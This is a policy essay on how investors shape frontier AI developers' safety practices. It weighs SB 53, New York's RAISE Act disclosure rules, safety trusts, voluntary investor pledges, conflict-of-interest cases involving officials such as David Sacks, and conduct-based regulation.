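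Investors' access to Trump sometimes got results. In May, technology billionaires talked him out of an executive order. A month later, that access didn't protect Anthropic, whose shareholders included Founders Fund. A president can reverse a policy made by order as quickly as he made it. A statute would have given investors lasting protection, but Congress never passed the one they wanted.

### What SB 53 made developers do

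SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a written safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Most leading developers had already published such frameworks, but the law prevented them from quietly abandoning the documents and made violating them an offense. The fine is small, however. The maximum penalty for a violation equals roughly 16 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report. Bad publicity or a customer lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

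The developer also decides which commitments to include in its framework. SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026, because the law sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. xAI still got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings.

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring outside audits and making developers pay much more for serious failures. Its defeat left those decisions with the companies. Andreessen Horowitz helped defeat the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had their own reasons for not wanting auditors.

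## Rules and company structures that could limit investor influence

SB 53 applies to large developers regardless of who owns them. Lawmakers, companies and investors have also tried measures aimed at the owners, such as disclosing who they are or giving safety decisions to someone else. These measures address different ways an investor's beliefs can shape a developer's norms, and most leave at least one of those ways unaddressed.

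### Disclosure of owners and their rights

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does require large AI developers to report some of their owners. Governor Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the duty begins on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that took in more than $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous year. Under the text in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Whom it must name depends on whether it has a stock market listing:

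- A private developer lists everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the previous five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed, it names only those who own 50% or more.

In the earlier example, an investor's stake fell from 5% to 4.5% when it skipped a funding round. That investor would drop off the list of current owners but presumably stay on the list of former owners for five years. If the developer then went public, its later filings would no longer list the investor at all.

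The 50% threshold makes the rule nearly useless for publicly listed developers. Anthropic wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google, which together own more than a quarter of it. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits, so officials will have to decide whether that counts as an "interest" of 50%. xAI would have to name its owner, SpaceX, and perhaps Musk. If OpenAI is still private when it files, it would have to name Microsoft and its own nonprofit parent.

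A list of names also reveals little about influence. Microsoft couldn't elect a single OpenAI director in 2023, and its power came from computers, investment money it hadn't yet paid and job offers. The act doesn't mention board seats, vetoes or conditions on funding, but it lets the state's new oversight office decide what else the statement must contain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the office's power to add reporting requirements as broad, so the office could probably ask for a list of investors' vetoes without a new law. Developers would object that these terms are confidential, and some are, but the list would let outsiders see whether any investor had the right to block or force a release.

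New York's lawmakers listed greater transparency as an aim of the amended act, which requires developers to file ownership information. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. The fine for not filing in New York is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the rule covers. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear from the text whether the list will include their owners' names. If it doesn't, only regulators will learn from the filings who owns the developers. Nobody can yet say whether the filings will change how investors behave.

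### Safety decisions that shareholders can't overrule

A developer can limit investors' formal control over safety by giving safety decisions to people whom investors cannot replace. Independent directors, who have no business ties to the company or its main investors, offer the least protection because shareholders can usually vote them out. A safety committee with its own power to stop a release offers more. A trust that chooses the directors offers more still, as long as nobody can easily change its powers.

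OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows the limits of this approach. Investors had no right to remove the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, but the directors lost the dispute anyway. A committee's power may also depend on how much money the company has. Suppose a committee delays a model for two months, and the main investor responds by withholding a $3 billion payment. If the developer spends $1 billion a month, it can wait if it has $10 billion in the bank, but with only $1 billion it has about four weeks to find another investor, cut its spending or persuade the committee to change its mind.

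Safety campaigners, state attorneys general and founders favor these structures, which also protect founders from shareholders. Critics ask who holds the trustees to account. At Anthropic, the trustees choose their own successors, and by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule them. The people best placed to discipline the trust are therefore the ones it is supposed to oversee. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take it to court. Both are elected, which gives the public some say, but they have many other duties and rely heavily on what the company reports.

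The public has little power to enforce an AI developer's stated purpose. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with that purpose. At a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety-minded investor with a large enough stake in Anthropic could therefore bring such a case, but a person who owns no shares could not, even if one of the company's models had harmed them.

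Removing investors' power doesn't remove ideology. Vinod Khosla blamed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal on the OpenAI directors' belief in effective altruism, and a trustee can hold beliefs as strong as an investor's. Longer fixed terms would make it harder to punish trustees for an unpopular decision, and publishing their reasons would help others criticize it. Neither New York nor California requires any of this. Both make large developers describe their internal governance practices for carrying out their safety frameworks, but a committee of the company's own executives might well satisfy that requirement.

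### What investors have promised

Voluntary standards are meant to direct investors' influence toward caution rather than reduce it, through the companies investors choose and the advice they give. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives, published a set of commitments that 35 venture firms had signed. Bloomberg's *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) named General Catalyst, Insight Partners and Lux Capital among them. The firms agreed to encourage startups to build internal support for responsible AI, forecast AI's risks and benefits, and audit and test their products. A longer guide explained how to set up a responsible AI team and run safety tests.

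The US Commerce Department had advised on the text of the commitments. A senior official said such commitments could be "a bridge to regulation," according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). There was no penalty for breaking them. Gaurab Bansal, who ran the coalition, hoped that founders and investors would check whether the other side kept its word.

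Others in the industry ridiculed the idea. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, reported a joke that a list of investors to avoid had just come out, and said some people suspected the firms of trying to please politicians. The newsletter dismissed this as drama, but objected to the vague definitions, the limiting approach to testing and the lack of optimism about technology. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* warned that the push could hold back innovation. The Information profiled Hemant Taneja, the head of General Catalyst and a founder of the coalition, as the investor who had "earned Andreessen's ire", and reported that other venture investors had jeered at his belief in combining profit with purpose.

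The joke about a list to avoid has a practical basis, because if founders dislike being asked about tests, a firm that asks will lose deals to firms that don't. The complaint about vagueness is also fair, since "forecast AI risks" could mean a month of work or a single page. SoftBank's investment arm also signed the commitments, but the condition SoftBank attached to OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 concerned OpenAI's structure, not its testing. SoftBank may have raised testing in private, but the commitments gave outsiders no way to find out.

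Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) examined 12 leading American venture firms and startup accelerators, including Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Sequoia. Only three mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology in their investments. This count is based on what firms chose to publish, so it may miss some careful investors and include some careless ones.

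Another group of investors published a much more political standard. In Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, Paladin and 20 others, including the NATO Innovation Fund, make 14 voluntary commitments for new investments they lead. They promise to ensure that companies test AI models robustly, protect them against misuse and look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities". They will also try to avoid investing alongside anyone controlled by a country the US government considers a concern, and they want to back technology that strengthens the defense of "free and open societies".

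Paladin's standard shows that an openly political belief can lead investors to ask for more testing, but the same belief could also lead them to oppose a safeguard. For example, an investor committed to strengthening American defense might have urged Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms in February. The investors who signed the standard let companies decide how to carry out its commitments, and the two commitments on national security apply only as far as the investors' duties to their own backers allow. None of the signatories is among the main investors in the leading developers, so the standard has had little chance to affect those companies.

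### The Reframe Venture survey

Investors may not need a pledge to favor safety if they expect it to be profitable. Reframe Venture, a group based in Britain that promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. It found that 73% of them, and 83% of those with more than five years' experience, thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*).

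Those who answered the survey were probably unusually sympathetic to the idea that responsible practice pays. Reframe asked for volunteers in its own newsletter, Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), which also advertised its training courses and a tool for checking startups' AI practices. It wanted 100 answers and had 50 by December, but finished with 56. If, for example, 200 investors saw the invitation and half of them thought responsible practice paid, answers from 41 believers and 15 doubters would produce a result of 73%. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

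The same survey found that belief in responsible AI was much more common than action on it. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, Reframe's research lead, Oliver Nixon, wrote that only 14% of respondents (about eight people) rated their firm's assessment of AI risk as good. Just 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026). Selection bias probably makes these results more worrying, because investors who ignore Reframe's newsletter are unlikely to do better, although people who have studied a subject may judge themselves more harshly.

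"Responsible AI" in this survey includes much more than the tests that matter most for advanced models. Nixon discusses customers who want secure systems and clear handling of their data, and he contrasts practical guidance on using AI with nonprofits' concern about frontier risks. An investor could agree that good data handling attracts customers and still consider testing whether a model will help users with pathogens a waste of money.

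Limited partners could add some pressure because general partners need their money for the next fund. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reported that 75% of respondents to an earlier survey saw the harms of data and AI technology as a significant long-term investment risk. About half of the venture investors in the Reframe survey expected the subject to come up when they next raised money.

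Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures about AI systems so that investors can compare developers before investing. They don't think markets alone can protect society. They argue that investors become more willing to take risks when enthusiasm for AI is high. Investors may therefore scrutinize developers least when developers can raise the most money.

### Investors in public office

Conflict-of-interest rules could limit the influence investors have through law and government. In the United States, it is a crime for most federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless they sell the investment or get a waiver. David Sacks got waivers, including one for cryptocurrency that, as quoted by The Lever, covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning policies that affect a whole industry and not just one named company.

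While Sacks advised President Trump on AI, he kept 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to a New York Times count reported by TheWrap. In an NPR story republished by Michigan Public as *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), government ethics expert Kathleen Clark said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that she thought allowed him to profit from his position.

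Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a large cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*, he also dismissed the Times article as a string of anecdotes that didn't support its headline. Fortune (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had disposed of more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But his filings didn't disclose what his remaining investments were worth, so the count of 449 is a poor measure of how much he could gain.

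Some of the remaining investments were closely related to his official work. In July 2025 Craft funded Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that the announcement described Craft as co-founded by the White House's AI adviser.

Sacks faced looser rules because he was a special government employee, a temporary post limited to 130 working days a year, whose holders can keep outside jobs. In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2025) announced an inquiry by eight Democratic and independent members of Congress into whether he had exceeded that limit. Reuters reported that he left the post in March 2026, saying his time was up, and became co-chair of the president's science council. The Daily Signal reported that Marc Andreessen was joining the council, along with the heads of Meta and Nvidia.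 The council only makes recommendations, but its members can press their views on the government without giving up their companies.

A similar problem arose at the Pentagon, whose technology chief, Emil Michael, owned shares in xAI. On December 18, 2025, he received an official certificate for selling them, and four days later the department announced a further agreement with the company. International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* put the later sale at $24 million. He then led the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an xAI competitor. He argued that no private company should dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026), but someone without xAI shares could have made the same argument.

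Stricter rules would remove an official's financial motive for favoring light regulation, but not his belief in it. Sacks had argued for light regulation for years and would presumably have done so in office even with no investments. Selling his investments would still have helped the public judge his advice, because critics could no longer have attributed it to his portfolio. The usual objection is that fewer people who understand the industry will serve if they must sell everything. The rules also apply only to officials themselves. Hashim (November 2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the three directors of a political group promoting AI were executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm.

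### Raskin's inquiry into 1789 Capital

Donald Trump Jr. holds no office, so the rules that applied to Sacks don't apply to him. Jamie Raskin relied on congressional oversight instead. In an August 2026 letter accusing 1789 Capital of corruption, he demanded a list of the firm's investments, its communications with federal officials, and its records on hiring Trump Jr. and on vetting companies (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

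1789 Capital's lawyers rejected the accusations in September and provided none of the records. They said the firm welcomed legitimate oversight but called Raskin's method a "spaghetti-against-the-wall approach", according to CBS News' *Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm rejects House Democrat's accusations* (2026). They also said the firm's investment strategy was older than the administration.

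The timing fits Raskin's suspicion better in some cases than in others. Hadrian Automation, a defense contractor, won nearly $1 billion in Navy and Army contracts in March 2026, after 1789 Capital had invested. Raskin says these were its first federal contracts. But Anduril took over a $22 billion headset contract from Microsoft in February 2025, before reports that 1789 Capital was buying a stake, so an investor could have learned about that contract from the news.

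In November Raskin asked Hadrian and three other companies for two years of communications with the firm. He will chair the House Judiciary Committee from January, which will give him more power to obtain records. But days before the request, Trump had ordered federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Raskin called the order "blatantly unlawful", according to the Associated Press's *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (2026).

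### Foreign states as shareholders

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can demand changes to a deal it reviews, and the president can block the deal. Even a seat for an observer at board meetings can trigger a review, so foreign state funds have a strong reason to accept shares without board rights. Those shares give them no formal control and fewer chances to advise the company.

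The review does little to limit the influence that comes from a developer's hopes for more money, which worried Dario Amodei when Anthropic sought investment from the Gulf. A fund can follow every condition and still have influence if the developer expects to need another $10 billion from it next year.

People who worry about espionage favor strict review, and the signatories of Paladin's principles probably would too. Developers that need Gulf money have reason to want quick approvals. Because the committee considers national security, it has more reason to ask who can copy a model than whether the investor wants shorter tests. The reviewers could also show favoritism, because they work for an administration that may have its own dealings with the foreign government.

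### The case against judging investors by their beliefs

Some people would reject any rule that treats investors differently because of their views. Andreessen has a right to call AI safety a mistake, and Jaan Tallinn has the same right to call for a global off switch. If investors could be barred from buying shares for speaking openly, many would keep quiet without changing their minds, and the public would know less about the people who fund AI.

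American courts would probably strike down a direct political test of investors. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private companies into punishing a group for its views. The case concerned a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now contains the RAISE Act's oversight office. This kind of protection also covers supporters of regulation. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. An administration with the power to vet investors' opinions could have used that power against Anthropic's early backers.

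In November, Trump Jr. defended his freedom to invest, saying he shouldn't have to "sit in a corner, suck my thumb and wait" until his family left politics. That is a reasonable objection to banning politicians' relatives from business, but it doesn't resolve questions about inside information. Raskin weakened his case by also attacking the firm's "anti-woke" politics. Dates, contracts and messages could show corruption whatever the firm's partners believe, and an inquiry limited to that evidence would look much less like a political test.

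A test of investors' beliefs would also be hard to design. Khosla, a Democrat who opposed SB 1047, would pass a test that favored Democrats, and Musk, whose company got an F for safety, would pass one that favored investors who had called for caution. A rule against funds that oppose AI regulation would have kept Founders Fund's $1.25 billion out of Anthropic, the best-rated developer. It would also have punished the fund's limited partners, who may not share Peter Thiel's opinions.

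However, investors' right to hold opinions doesn't entitle them to veto company decisions in secret. A law could forbid all investors from overruling a safety committee, or require every developer to publish its investors' vetoes, regardless of their beliefs. A private company can also refuse an investor's money, as Anthropic did with Saudi investors in 2024, without the government restricting anyone's speech.

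### Regulating what developers do

Rules on conduct apply regardless of what a company or its investors believe. According to Morrison Foerster, New York and California require large developers to publish safety frameworks. By the time they release a model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. New York also requires them to send the state a quarterly summary of risks from models they use internally, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

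Consider again the investor with one board seat who wants to skip a month of tests, and suppose that the developer's published framework promises those tests:

| Measure | Effect on the investor's request |
|---|---|
| Ownership disclosure | Officials may learn the investor's name, but the release can go ahead |
| Safety committee or trust | The committee can refuse, if the company can afford to lose the investor's money |
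| Voluntary investor standard | A signatory would be going back on a promise, with no penalty |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None, unless the investor holds public office |
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign state fund might not have the board seat in the first place |
| Conduct rules | The developer would risk a fine for breaking its own framework |

Conduct rules also help when founders weaken a safety policy to attract investors, because investors cannot exempt a company from the law. They also apply to Musk, who needs no encouragement from investors to release models early. In both cases, conduct rules are clearly better than rules about ownership.

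The developer writes its own safety framework. If an investor persuades the board to remove a month of tests from it, the company only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. A stricter law could set the tests itself, though Andreessen Horowitz would reply that such rules are hard to define and soon go out of date. Investors can also lobby against conduct rules, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases before it took effect. Conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure of political donations therefore matter even to someone who wants to regulate only conduct.

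New York will soon collect information about who owns AI developers and about serious incidents. From 2028, its oversight office must produce an annual report on these incidents, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to use the report to compare a developer's incidents with its owners.
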